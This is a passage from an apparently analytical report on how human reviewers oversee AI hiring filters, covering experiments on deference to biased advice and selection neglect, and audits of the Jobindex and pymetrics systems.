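Even this small amount of deference changed who lost out. People deciding alone somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also led to discrimination against Italians. Occasional deference can outweigh a slight preference for women. If an AI always graded the man higher and people followed it in one pair out of ten, the share of men chosen would rise from 50% to 55%.

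Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That seems right about how much advice people took. However, they also found that a better grade from the AI made an applicant more likely to be chosen after they accounted for the applicant's characteristics, so the advice did have an influence of its own. People's stated preferences for particular kinds of applicant also affected their choices, to about the same extent whether they had a fair AI, a generic one or none.

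In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals gave some hints about why they had held back. They doubted that an AI could grade an interview, and thought they were better at judging individual cases. They also complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, so they couldn't tell which to trust. They said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted. Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 people, but their answers suggest that some bias survives oversight because reviewers think their employer wants it.

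### Whether a better AI makes recruiters careless

Some researchers worry that people stop paying attention once an AI becomes good enough. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled how this could happen and tested the model on professional recruiters.

In the model, a reviewer can either accept the AI's advice or make the effort to check the case, and checking always gives the right answer. Suppose the effort of checking offsets a fifth of the value of a correct decision, so reviewers check whenever the advice has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time in every kind of case, they check everything and make no mistakes, but if it is right 85% of the time, they check nothing and get 15% of cases wrong. The more accurate AI therefore leads to worse decisions, unless it is so close to perfect that checking no longer matters.

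Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to evaluate 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, and the recruiters judged only whether each person's maths ability was high enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua paid them their normal hourly rate, $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions of it, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with AI knew which version they had and how accurate it was. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with AI if they had it, and learned after each of these decisions whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they got no feedback.

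| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

(The 53% is puzzlingly low. Two people who are each right three quarters of the time, and who make unrelated mistakes, would agree on about 62% of applications.)

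Recruiters with the 85% version of the AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% version spent 10 seconds longer. The title suggests that good AI makes recruiters less attentive, but these times fit better with weaker AI making them more attentive. The recruiters with the 75% version did not open significantly more sections of the applications, though, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

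The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua also used a 10-point scale that gave recruiters more credit for confidence when they were right and less when they were wrong. The group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale, a borderline result. The benefit came mainly from recruiters with more hiring experience.

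Recruiters with the 85% version did slightly better than those with no AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. A passage in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), overstates the findings with the claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none at all.

The column of recruiters' accuracy also shows that overriding recommendations could make decisions worse on balance. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% version would have been right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who had it were right only 74% of the time. Even recruiters with the near-perfect version lost about 15 points by disagreeing with it.

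Dell'Acqua argues that following the better AI more often lowered accuracy, and supports this with an analysis based on the random assignment of recruiters to the 75% and 85% versions. But that analysis shows no clear effect on right-or-wrong accuracy and only a marginal one on the 10-point scale. A better explanation may be that recruiters sometimes got the wrong answer even when they checked, whereas in the model checking always produces the right answer. Working alone, they were right 72% of the time, which made them less accurate than any of the AIs they were supposed to correct.

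### Attempts to make reviewers check

Warning reviewers is a more direct remedy for inattention than deliberately giving them a worse AI. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of warning in an experiment on shortlisting job applicants with an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system, while others were told that it could make errors or that they were responsible for the decision.

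The idea came from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people either weigh information carefully or rely on shortcuts. The researchers expected both warnings to make people weigh information more carefully, but only the warning about errors led people to check the AI's output more intensively. People who read that warning also rated their own decisions more highly.

This is awkward for employers, because making a named person responsible is one of the easiest ways to appear to comply with a rule on human oversight. The experiment suggests that reviewers need a reason to think the AI might be wrong, but it doesn't show that a warning is enough to improve decisions. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this was a correlation, and conscientious people may do both.

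The experiment also varied how far the dashboard condensed the data about each applicant. Participants who saw highly condensed data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it. Kupfer and colleagues therefore recommend giving reviewers less condensed data as well as warning them about errors.

Their result suggests another reading of the recruiter experiment. Dell'Acqua's instructions said that the 75% version had made "some mistakes" and the 85% version "a few mistakes", in both cases on candidates who were close calls. The groups had different warnings as well as different AIs, so some of the extra 10 seconds may have come from the warning. If so, an employer could get the same attention by telling recruiters about a good model's errors. None of these experiments tested this directly, and more attention may not help much, because the recruiters who spent the extra time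 ended up about as accurate as the AI they were checking.

Wilson and colleagues studied the *implicit association test* as a possible remedy for stereotyping. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here race and status, to detect associations the person may not be aware of. Some employers already use such tests in bias training. In half of the conditions, people took the test before choosing candidates, and in the other half they took it afterwards.

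People who took the test first made about 13% more choices that ran against the stereotypes. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs, and they favoured Asian candidates over white candidates less often for low-status jobs. A University of Washington press release overstates this as a 13% drop in bias. Task order affected choices for high-status and low-status jobs differently overall, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

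It is also unclear whether the test helped people resist the AI. The significant interaction was between task order and job status, not between task order and the AI's recommendations, so people may have stereotyped less in general while following the AI as much as before. Their test scores also did not help predict their choices, so if the test works, it may work as a reminder.

Correcting the AI had more consistent effects. In the American study, people chose evenly when the AI was neutral, and in the European study, the fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. Removing bias from advice works partly because people defer to the advice, which is also how a bad model's errors spread.

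### Why some reviewers followed the AI so closely

The three experiments that measured how far people followed advice gave very different answers.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues | Dell’Acqua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 528 online participants | 1,411 HR and banking professionals | 181 freelance recruiters |
| Task | Pick three of five | Pick one of two | Interview or not |
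| Candidates | Four equally qualified | Different performance | Different maths ability |
| Payment | Flat fee | Depended on the person chosen | Hourly rate plus accuracy bonus |
| Information about the AI | Nothing about its quality | Which characteristics it used | Its accuracy, with practice and feedback |
| Choices that matched the AI | 85% to 91% with severe bias | About 55% | 53% to 85% |

The percentages in the last row have different baselines. In the first two studies, a reviewer who ignored the AI would match it about half the time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would match it more often, because they and the AI were both looking for the same right answer. If their mistakes were unrelated to those of the 85% version, they would have agreed with it on about 66% of applications without seeing its advice. They actually agreed on 74%. So the advice had a fairly modest effect in both studies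 of professionals, and a strong effect only among the online participants.

The professionals may have responded differently from the online participants because of their experience or because they saw different candidates. The online participants saw equally good candidates and had little reason to disagree with the AI, whereas the professionals saw candidates who differed in ways they cared about. The two explanations are hard to separate because no study gave professionals evenly matched candidates. Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience made no detectable difference to people's choices, which slightly favours the second explanation, although probably few of their participants were full-time recruiters.

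The amount of reading probably contributed too. Reviewers with four minutes to read five full résumés had little time to form an independent view, and a tick or a cross was a quick substitute. The European professionals had only six facts about each applicant, in a small table. They had also just told the researchers which characteristics they preferred, so they started with their own opinions.

Pay does not explain the difference between the American and European results. The European professionals would have earned more by following the AI, so if they had known it was better than they were, the incentive should have made them follow it more closely than people on a flat fee. But they had no feedback from which to learn this. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did have feedback, and the more accurate their AI was, the more they followed it.

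The strength of the bias doesn't explain much either, since the American participants followed a moderately biased AI about as closely as a severely biased one. Warnings about discrimination also seem to have had little effect on their own. The European professionals followed the fair AI no more than the one they had been warned about.

None of the three studies had reviewers judge a candidate before seeing the advice on that candidate. The Americans made their unaided choices in a separate scenario, the Europeans stated only general preferences, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised alone on other applications. Random assignment can show that advice changed choices on average, but not which individual decisions it changed or whether a reviewer who had already committed to a view would give it up. Asking for a judgment first might well reduce deference, but these experiments did not test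 this.

These experiments also lasted about an hour at most, and nobody got or lost a job because of them. Logs from recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex and from child-welfare screeners, which later sections cover, are better evidence about deference at work.

### Candidates who stay on the screen

In all three studies, reviewers could see and choose the candidates the AI had marked down. The results therefore apply to scores shown alongside candidates, and would be badly misleading if applied to a filter that removes candidates before review. With the severely biased AI in the American study, a qualified candidate marked with a red cross still had about a 55% chance of an interview for a high-status job. If the AI had removed these candidates before participants saw the list, that chance would have been zero.

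The remedies have the same limit, because a warning about errors may persuade a reviewer to look again at a candidate with a poor score, but not at one the filter has already removed. Even a sceptical reviewer has to guess what the removed candidates were like, and may treat the visible candidates as a random sample of everyone who applied, which is known as selection neglect.

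## Experiments on how people reason about items they never see

Selection neglect can badly mislead a reviewer about the whole pool. In the earlier example, 35% of the passed set were qualified, so a reviewer who neglected selection would conclude that 350 of the 1,000 applicants were qualified, when only 100 were. Economists have measured how common this mistake is, using games in which the researcher knows the right answer.

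### Averaging the numbers on the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people in a laboratory at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more numbers, giving priority to those on the same side of 100 as their guess. Someone who guessed "above" saw all the remaining numbers over 100, and saw lower ones only if fewer than three high ones remained. Participants then estimated the average, and could earn up to €18 for accuracy. They knew how the computer selected the numbers, and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

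In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw the first 150 and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110, while the 50 and the 90 stayed hidden. That participant could work out that two numbers below 100 were missing. The possible numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would say 130.

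The median answer was 120. In a control group, whose screens also showed a 70 for each missing low number, it was 110. The bias was smaller in some rounds, and in three of the eight the median answer was correct, but in every round the two groups' answers differed in the direction that neglect predicts.

Few people consistently made half of the necessary correction, though a median of 120 might suggest that most did. Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers, for 224 participants in three versions of the task. About a third were close to the correct calculation, and 51 people (23%) averaged only the numbers they could see. Many of the others were inconsistent from round to round, though on average they too leaned towards the visible numbers. Roughly half of the participants gave answers that followed a stable pattern, and 87% of that group either corrected fully for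 the hidden numbers or ignored them completely.

### Forgetting the hidden numbers or failing to calculate

People might ignore hidden numbers because they never think of them, or because they think of them but can't do the calculation. The second explanation looks weak, because almost 80% of participants answered correctly when Enke asked them directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. Enke also ran several more versions of the task to distinguish between the two explanations.

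In one version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random, so there was no selection bias to correct and the best guess for each hidden number was 100. Participants ignored the hidden numbers about as much as before.

Another pair of versions changed how hard the visible numbers were to add up. Every number below 100 was now a 70, so a participant who had guessed "above" knew exactly what was missing. Some participants saw easy screens (130, 130, 130, 130) and others saw awkward ones (150, 104, 148, 114). Remembering the missing 70s should be equally difficult with both. The median answer on the easy screens showed no neglect, while neglect was substantially higher on the awkward ones. Having two numbers to average instead of six reduced neglect by a similar amount.

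Enke put a one-line hint on the screen telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers, the hint reduced the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30. This suggests many participants could correct for the missing numbers but hadn't thought to do so. The remaining error suggests some people were also confused about the logic.

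The result for awkward numbers is probably the most relevant to screening. A recruiter checking 200 applications against a list of requirements already has a lot to keep track of, and nothing on the screen reminds them of the 800 that the filter removed.

### When people don't know the selection rule

Enke's participants knew how the computer chose what to show them, whereas a reviewer behind an opaque filter does not know how items were chosen. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) compared people who knew the selection rule with people who did not. Each of 186 students in Valencia had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball but only a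 tenth of the blue ones, chosen at random. The student then guessed how many red balls were in the urn, for a possible prize of €10, and stated how confident they were.

This rule makes every urn look very red. Even with 10 red balls in the urn, slightly more than half of the balls the computer shows will be red on average. With 40 red balls, the average is 87%.

A third of the students knew the exact rule for which balls the computer showed. Another third knew that the computer drew five balls and showed only some of them, but not how it chose which to show. The rest did not know that any balls were hidden.

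| What students knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Average guess in the last round | Students who won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% | 36.6 | 55% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53% | 51.0 | 47% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 57% | 49.8 | 39% |

If students had guessed without bias, about 33% of their guesses would have been 60 and their average guess would have been close to 36.7. Students who knew the rule came very close to both figures. The other two groups guessed much too high, and their guesses rose as they saw more balls. About 60% of the guesses in those groups matched what someone would guess if they treated the visible balls as a fair sample.

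Students who didn't know the rule had no way of calculating the right answer. A reviewer who tries to work out a filter's recall from the passed set has the same problem. But these students could have been less confident, and instead they were about as confident as the students who knew the rule. Average confidence also rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, although the rise was not statistically significant among students who knew only that some draws were hidden. Many of them were looking at samples that were almost entirely red, even though they knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

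López-Pérez and colleagues conclude that people can account for selection when they know precisely how it works, and otherwise simplify the problem by assuming there is none. They also offer a more charitable explanation for part of the result. A student who wasn't sure whether the computer was hiding balls might see only one ball, or none, in a round and reasonably infer that it had drawn very few. This can't explain the behaviour of students whose urns had 60 red balls. López-Pérez and colleagues calculate that those students should eventually have recognised the bias, but there was no sign that they did.

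The condition in which students knew only that some draws were hidden seems closest to the position of a reviewer who knows that a filter exists but not what it removes. Knowing that draws were hidden made no significant difference to the students' guesses.

Enke's participants knew the rule, but many still neglected selection, probably because their task was harder than the urn task. A student who knew the rule in the urn task could count the red balls and divide by the number of draws, whereas Enke's participants had to fill in the missing values and average six numbers.

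### Learning from projects that other people accepted

Reviewers also learn from experience which candidates turn out well, but only from candidates whom somebody accepted. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, built an investment game around this problem. For each project, a computer rolled three ten-sided dice, and the project succeeded if they added up to at least 22. An investor saw one die and then decided whether to pay €1 for a project that would return €3.40 if it succeeded. Investing was worthwhile only if the visible die showed a 9 or a 10.

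The experiment, held in Berlin, had 192 participants in groups of three. In the main version, each member of a group saw a different die. Members also saw a record of how the other members' projects had turned out, sorted by the number on their own die. The record included only projects in which the others had invested.

The record was accurate, but it made projects look better than they were. When an investor sees a 6, the project has only a 15% chance of success. But if the other members invest only when their own dice show 6 or more, 30% of the projects with a 6 in the investor's record will have succeeded. Based on that rate, the investor expects to get back €1.02 for each €1 invested, when the true figure is 51 cents.

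By the last five rounds, participants were willing to invest on 36% of the possible die values, when 20% would have been most profitable. The figure was 28% in a control version where the record also included the projects that other members had rejected. Showing the results of rejected projects therefore removed about half of the excess investment. Selection can't account for the other half, and Barron and colleagues think that some participants may have just liked investing.

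The participants knew how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the record and worked out the odds themselves. Knowing this helped somewhat, because people who didn't know it invested even more, but the record still misled the participants.

In another version of the experiment, a computer that could see all three dice replaced one member of each group and invested only in projects that would succeed. The human investors became even more optimistic, and invested on 42% of die values. A more accurate filter might likewise mislead reviewers more about the people it rejects, because the people it passes are less like everyone else.

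In the other version, all three members saw the same die, and they invested on 29% of values, about the same as the control group. If they had all accepted projects with a 9, their record of those projects was complete, so relying on it without correcting for selection did no harm. Selection misleads people when it depends on something they can't see, which is an argument for showing reviewers a filter's criteria and scores, although they still won't know how people below the threshold would have done.

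Barron and colleagues then ran a simpler experiment online, in which each participant made one set of investment choices after seeing a record of other people's accepted projects. Participants also chose among lotteries with stated odds, with one set using the true odds of success and another using the odds the record seemed to show. In the main version, 47% of the 202 participants invested exactly as they did in the lotteries based on the record, and 3% invested exactly as they did in those based on the true odds. Overall, about 80% neglected selection at least partly.

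People did better with two dice than with three, but most of the neglect remained. With three dice, it made no difference if participants first answered questions that pointed towards the problem, or if they saw a table of how many projects earlier investors had accepted.

### How far the results apply to professional reviewers

None of these experiments had reviewers work only with items that had passed a hard cut and then estimate what the cut had removed. The participants dealt with numbers, balls and dice, and had no prior knowledge to draw on. A recruiter may remember what unfiltered applications used to look like. That memory could correct the impression given by the applications that passed, or it could be out of date.

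There is little evidence that professional experience helps people account for selection. In the urn task, students who had taken more statistics courses did no better. López-Pérez and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer of advertisements in which companies promoted their best-performing investment funds. Both experts and novices responded as if the companies had not selected the funds. This is the only evidence here about people with relevant expertise, and choosing a fund differs from choosing a job candidate.

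In Enke's Bonn experiment, some participants completed six practice rounds and learned the true average after every two rounds, but they then neglected hidden numbers as much as people who had no practice. Six rounds is not many, but most reviewers get even less feedback, since they never find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

Higher stakes might make people think harder. Participants in all three studies could earn money for good answers, but the sums were small, and none of the studies isolated the effect of larger ones. Enke found that people who took longer showed less neglect, but the relationship was weak. If the relationship were causal, someone who ignored the hidden numbers would need about four extra minutes per estimate to account for them fully, whereas participants spent 48 seconds on average.

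It is also unclear whether reviewers would overrate or underrate the filter, because the experiments measured only beliefs about averages and proportions, and no participant had to judge a filter. A reviewer who thinks the rejected pile is as good as the passed set should believe that the filter has thrown away 280 qualified people and be alarmed. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study made the opposite mistake, assuming that they had missed few documents when they had missed most of them. Both errors come from relying on what is visible. Enke's finding that hidden items often don't come to mind suggests that reviewers would rarely become alarmed.

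Selection neglect may also be harmless for some of a reviewer's work. The investors in the Berlin experiment learned from vetted projects and applied the lesson to unvetted ones. A recruiter who always works behind the same filter learns from vetted candidates to judge other vetted candidates, and for that purpose the candidates who passed are the right sample. Selection neglect becomes a problem when the employer changes the filter, hires through a route that bypasses it, or asks the recruiter whether the filter is working.

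### What would help reviewers allow for the filter

These experiments suggest that telling reviewers the selection rule or showing them some rejected items would help more than a general warning. They don't establish this, because they don't compare the three remedies on the same task.

How well a warning works seems to depend on what the person already knows. Enke's hint worked fairly well on people who knew the rule and needed only a reminder to use it. In the urn task, knowing that some draws were hidden did not help students who didn't know the rule. If reviewers don't know the rule either, a notice that "the system may have excluded suitable candidates" would probably change little, because it gives them no information they can use in a calculation.

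In the urn task, disclosing the rule corrected the guesses fully, but that rule fitted into one sentence. Barron and colleagues' participants had a full description of how the dice worked and still followed the misleading record. Recruiters might be able to use an explanation such as "we removed everyone without a nursing licence", but a list of the weights in a model with hundreds of inputs would probably be much less useful.

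Showing reviewers rejected items may therefore be the better remedy when a filter is complicated, since this worked even in the dice game. But participants there saw the results of every project that other members had faced, whereas an employer would probably show only a sample, which reviewers could weight incorrectly. Suppose a recruiter reads the 200 applications that passed and a random 80 of the 800 that didn't, and finds 70 qualified people in the first set and 3 in the second. A recruiter who pools the two sets will conclude that 26% of applicants are qualified (73 of 280). But the sample covers only a tenth of the rejected applications. Scaling the 3 up to 30 gives 100 qualified people out of 1,000, or 10%. Since so many of Enke's participants averaged whatever was on the screen, it would be safer for the software to do this calculation and display the result.

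## Logs and audits of hiring systems in use

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters can look for the people their filter passed over. When a recruiter opens a vacancy, the software first shows a slate of 100 candidates that a model has chosen from more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can contact people on the slate, search the database for others, or skip the slate and rely on searching alone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed the logs of 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled in this way over 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025. (Kaya works at Jobindex.)

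The model compares the text of the job advert with that of each CV and predicts how well they match. It learned from the replies of earlier candidates whom recruiters had contacted. Recruiters did not defer to it much. They skipped the slate for 37% of vacancies, and on average they looked at 106 candidates per vacancy and contacted 23.

These were working recruiters filling real vacancies, unlike the online participants who followed severely biased advice up to 90% of the time. But nobody assigned vacancies to the slate at random, which weakens one of the study's main claims.

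### What Jobindex recruiters recovered

Kaya and Bogers measured how evenly each step treated men and women using a *gender parity ratio*, the share of available women selected divided by the share of available men selected. People counted as available if their CV was online that month. A ratio of 1 means equal shares. If equal numbers of men and women were available, a ratio of 0.8 would mean 80 women selected for every 100 men.

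| Candidates | Gender parity ratio |
|---|---|
| All 100 on the slate | 0.642 |
| Top of the model's list | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the slate | 0.791 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the slate | 0.813 |
| Contacted through searches made after viewing the slate | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who viewed the slate | 0.854 |

The second row is hypothetical. If recruiters contacted 23 people for a vacancy, the row counts the model's top 23 candidates as though Jobindex had contacted them automatically.

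Recruiters who viewed the slate improved on it in two ways. They chose more evenly from the 100 people on it than the model's own ranking would have done, and then they found other people by searching. The second source seems to have been the larger one. The combined ratio of 0.854 is much closer to 0.876 than to 0.791, which implies that only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the slate, or roughly six per vacancy. (A search covers the whole database, so some of the others may have been on the slate too.)

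This is evidence that reviewers can recover from a filter's errors when the filter isn't final. If recruiters had been able to choose only from the slate, and had chosen from it in the same way, the ratio would have stayed at 0.791.

The recruiters could have chosen differently. If the database is evenly split, a slate with a ratio of about 0.65 contains around 40 women, which is more than enough for a balanced list of 23. A reviewer can therefore restore the balance between groups even after a hard cut, by passing over more men. This would not help a particular woman whom the model had left off the slate, although at Jobindex a recruiter could still find her.

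### Whether viewing the slate made searches fairer

Kaya and Bogers argue that combining the model with recruiters is "more than the sum of its parts". Recruiters who viewed the slate first ended with a ratio of 0.854, compared with 0.813 for those who skipped it, and the researchers suggest that seeing the slate improved recruiters' later searches.

The logs are weak evidence for this because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the slate, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed. One way to check how much these decisions mattered is to compare the model's slates for vacancies where recruiters used them with its slates for the other vacancies. The model produced a slate for every vacancy, whether or not the recruiter looked at it, so any difference must come from the vacancies themselves.

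There was a difference. The top of the model's list had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters viewed the slate. Since the figure for all vacancies was 0.699, it must have been about 0.68 where they skipped it. That gap of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 gap between the two groups of contacted candidates. For the full slate of 100, the same calculation gives a gap of nearly 0.05. Recruiters may simply have used the slate for jobs in which a balanced list was easier to assemble. (The paper gives the difference in contacted candidates as 0.063 at one point, but that is the gap between the 0.876 and the 0.813.)

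The comparison between the slate and the people recruiters contacted is more reliable, because it can be made within the same vacancies. In vacancies where recruiters viewed the slate, the ratio rose from 0.710 at the top of the model's list to 0.854 among the people contacted.

When recruiters searched without the model, they didn't get an unfiltered view of the database either. The ratio among the candidates they looked at was 0.687, slightly lower than at the top of the model's list. It rose to 0.693 among those whose details they opened and to 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take the rise as a sign that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. They may be right, but they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate. The ratio could also have risen because keyword searches return many unsuitable men, whom recruiters then discard.

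Jobindex also hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but the masking would have made this difficult unless a candidate's career history revealed the hidden details. Recruiters on a site that displays names might do better or worse. Jobindex displayed names until 2021, and according to the study, the model's skew may come from choices recruiters made then.

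### What parity leaves out

The site-wide ratio of 0.854 treats everyone with a CV online as a possible candidate for every job. If many of the vacancies are for plumbers, it will partly reflect who trained as a plumber. It also hides large differences between job categories. Women were overrepresented among contacted candidates in only 13 of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications, 1.39 for executives and board members, and 0.73 in childcare, where women made up 64% of the CVs.

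The ratio also doesn't measure the quality of the candidates. Jobindex doesn't learn whom employers hire, so the closest measure of quality is whether candidates said they were interested. About 15% replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not reply. Vacancies with more balanced contact lists had a very slightly higher share of positive replies (a correlation of 0.067). This suggests that balance did not reduce interest much, but interested candidates may still be wrong for the job.

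### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Kaya and Bogers compare their ratios with a threshold of 0.8, which comes from American employment law. *Adverse impact* means that a selection procedure passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The usual check is the *four-fifths rule*, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A result below 0.8 is a warning sign. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass an employer's test, the ratio is 0.75.

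A low ratio can arise by chance in a small group, so researchers usually also require the difference to be statistically significant. Suppose a filter passes 20 of 30 white applicants and 15 of 30 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. If the filter instead passes 200 of 300 white applicants and 150 of 300 Black applicants, the ratio is the same, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

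The rule matters legally because of the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking requirement can be unlawful even if the employer did not mean to discriminate. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, traces the doctrine to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power's better-paid departments required a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests, and white employees were almost ten times more likely than Black employees to qualify.

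Even when the ratio is low, the employer in such a case can answer that the requirement is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would have done less harm.

The rule's official status in the US is now uncertain. In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sent the White House a final rule withdrawing its guidance on how to interpret adverse impact. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the text isn't public yet, and the withdrawal would not by itself remove liability, which comes from the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes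 that a large statistical disparity that an employer can't explain may also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Somebody who can't inspect a filter can still apply the four-fifths rule, because it requires only the number of people from each group whom the filter passed and rejected, not the filter's criteria or who was qualified. But somebody has to have kept those numbers, and a separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep data allowing analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

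### Four million applications at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from the vendor pymetrics on about 4.2 million applications, from December 2018 to December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

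When the researchers pooled all the applications, they found no adverse impact. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics staff had also pooled the data and reached the same conclusion.

Pooling results across positions can hide disparities within them, though. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal. They therefore calculated the ratios separately for each position, leaving out positions where too few applicants had reported their race.

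| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions analysed | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts correct for the large gaps that some positions will show by chance when hundreds are tested. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants is 17.6%. The researchers think even the uncorrected figures may be legally relevant, because an investigator may look at only one employer.

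The last row of the table roughly indicates how many people were involved, but it does not count qualified people whom the filter wrongly rejected, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well any applicant would have done the job. They also had no race data for about 60% of applicants, and they expect that they missed some adverse impact as a result.

The pattern matters for reviewers because an employer sees only its own positions. If a recruiter's model passes Black applicants at three quarters the rate of white applicants, the recruiter could discover this by counting everyone who applied, but not by looking only at those who passed or at a favorable average from the vendor.

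### Rejection from every position

The researchers counted how many people who applied through pymetrics more than once got no recommendations, an outcome they call *systemic rejection*. It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

The ten-position figure has attracted the most attention, although it is based on few people. Of nearly 3.4 million applicants, 84% applied only once and 522 applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of those 522 is about 20 people. The four-position figure is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people.

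Some applicants would be rejected everywhere even if the models had nothing in common. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues used an *independence baseline*, the rate at which the same set of positions would all reject if each had judged a different, randomly chosen applicant. If every position rejected 41.8% of people independently, the chance of four rejections from four applications would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than their baseline for every number of applications.

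There are good reasons to expect correlated rejections at pymetrics. The company stores a person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can affect applications throughout that period. Different companies also shared 42 of the models, although few applicants applied to two positions that used the same one.

However, the comparison with independence can't show that the models made mistakes. If some applicants were poor candidates for almost every position, even perfect assessors who never shared data would reject the same people more often than the baseline predicts.

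Bommasani and colleagues try to rule this out with an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independence baseline. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for all the employers to reject. We'd expect this match from that design, so it is weak evidence about whether real applicants would face correlated rejections from separate human reviewers.

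The study also estimates how widely a person would have to apply to escape systemic rejection. The researchers had pymetrics run the stored game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 people. The least successful of them would have been recommended by 52 models, or about 11%, so no one would have been rejected by every model.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each person's options to models linked by shared applicants. If somebody had applied for jobs A and B, for instance, the researchers treated B as a plausible option for A's other applicants. This gave each person an average of 145 models, from which the researchers drew at random. A person needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

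Most of the difference comes from a minority of people whom few models recommend. Someone recommended by 58% of models has almost no chance of failing with all of ten randomly chosen models. Someone recommended by 11% has about a 31% chance of failing with all ten, and still about a 5% chance with 25. Since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the figure of 25 depends heavily on a few applicants and is probably best read as "a good deal more than ten". It also comes from a simulation of one vendor's models and is based on recommendations, not interviews.

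### What employers did with the recommendations

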